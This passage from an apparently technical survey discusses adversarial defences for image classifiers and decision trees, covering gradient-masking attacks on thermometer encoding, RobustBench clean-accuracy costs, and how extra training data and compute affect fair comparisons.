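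One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel with a row of zeros and ones showing which thresholds it exceeds. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a pixel of 0.37 becomes 1110000000. Small changes to a pixel often leave its code unchanged, and the encoding's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives ordinary PGD no direction in which to change the pixels. The designers knew this and developed a special attack to test the defence. A CIFAR-10 network with both thermometer encoding and adversarial training kept about 80% accuracy under that attack.

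In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced the accuracy of a network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training to 30% at a budget of about 8/255. Their attack uses the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaces the encoding's steps with a smooth function to compute the gradient. The straight-through estimator that Schott and colleagues used on thresholded images is a simple version of this method. The 30% accuracy was lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, which had adversarial training alone. The encoding had made the network harder to attack with existing tools but probably less robust.

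A defence may still be breakable after its designers have tested it with an attack meant to be adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences, most of which their designers had tested this way. The team had to look for each defence's weak point separately, and no single attack worked on all of them.

Robust splitting changes which thresholds a tree uses, but the result is still an ordinary tree, so the exact attack and the certificates work on it without modification. Similarly, the distance formula for a linear model still applies after the model is defended. For these families, researchers can measure the gain from the defence exactly, as long as the solver finishes, though it ran out of time on two of Chen and colleagues' larger datasets. For a CNN, the measured gain is only as reliable as the attack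 on the defended network.

### What a defence costs in clean accuracy

The comparison of four models should also include clean accuracy, but papers on defended networks often leave out the undefended version. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected reference accuracies for the 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard. He compared each one with the best undefended model on the same dataset and, where possible, with an undefended model of the same architecture. For some models he had to use a related architecture instead, so this table gives the loss in clean accuracy only for exact matches.

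| Dataset and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average cost, same architecture | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

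The average drop in accuracy is larger when defended models are compared with the best undefended model of any architecture, ranging from 7.7 points for CIFAR-10 under L2 to 29.5 for CIFAR-100. This comparison also includes the benefit of a better architecture, so the same-architecture figures better reflect the effect of the defence alone. But some of those figures are based on few models (nine for CIFAR-10 under L2 and ten for CIFAR-100), and the reference accuracies come from published papers and public code with different training procedures.

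Comparing networks with related but different architectures can completely hide the accuracy lost to a defense. The most robust L2 network has slightly higher clean accuracy than its undefended reference, 95.51% against 95.34%. But the reference is a WideResNet with 40 layers, while the defended network has 70 layers and is also wider. An undefended network the size of the defended one might well be more accurate than both.

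Bunzel attributes the small drop in accuracy under L2 to a weaker attacker, which is plausible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. But an L2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, which the L∞ attacker can't, so neither set of attacks contains the other.

For trees, Chen and colleagues' experiments give a cleaner estimate of the accuracy lost to the defence because the same researchers trained both versions. Trees with and without robust splitting reached the same accuracy on ten-class MNIST (98.0%) and FashionMNIST (90.3%). On HIGGS, a physics dataset, robust splitting lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.9%. The loss therefore varies with the dataset at least as much as it does for CNNs, so a study can't take its estimate from another paper.

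The newest model that Bunzel found on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the most robust networks of that year still led all four rankings in 2026. The leaderboard is a questionable guide to the best defended network available in 2026, because defences may have improved since then while researchers stopped submitting models or moved to other tests. All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method that adjusts an already trained network. The ImageNet leader is a Swin transformer, not a CNN, so a study of CNNs can't use its 62.1% as the defended result for CNNs.

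### Extra data and computing time

Of the CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget, 26.5% used additional training data, as did 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models. On ImageNet, only one of the 30 did. Comparing a defended network trained on additional data with an undefended forest trained on the standard data changes the type of model, the defense and the training data at once.

Extra data may also help defended models more than undefended ones. Schmidt and colleagues proved that on some artificial data, learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an accurate one. Suppose the CNN with 88% in the invented table was trained on extra images and would reach only 80% without them. On the standard data, its lead over the defended forest, which scores 60%, would then be 20 points instead of 28. If the same images raised the forest to 62%, the lead with extra data would be 26 points.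 The 20-point and 26-point leads are both fair comparisons because in each case the two models have the same data. If a forest can't use the extra images, for example because the training program runs out of memory, the study should compare the models on the standard data and report results from the larger dataset separately.

Computing time is harder to equalize because some defences need much more computation than others. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs seven gradient calculations to alter each batch and an eighth to update the weights, so an epoch takes about eight times as long as usual. Defending a linear model only adds a calculation of the norm of its weights. GROOT is nearly as fast as ordinary tree training on large datasets, but the time for Chen and colleagues' single-tree method grows with the square of the number of examples at each split.

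If both CNNs train for the same number of hours, the undefended one could complete eight times as many epochs as the defended one, or use a larger network. If they train for the same number of epochs, the defended CNN gets eight times as much computation. Neither rule is obviously right, and Rice and colleagues found that extra epochs can reduce a defended network's robustness. The study should let each model train until its validation accuracy stops improving, using robust accuracy for the defended models. It should also report the training hours, the hardware and the number of attack steps.
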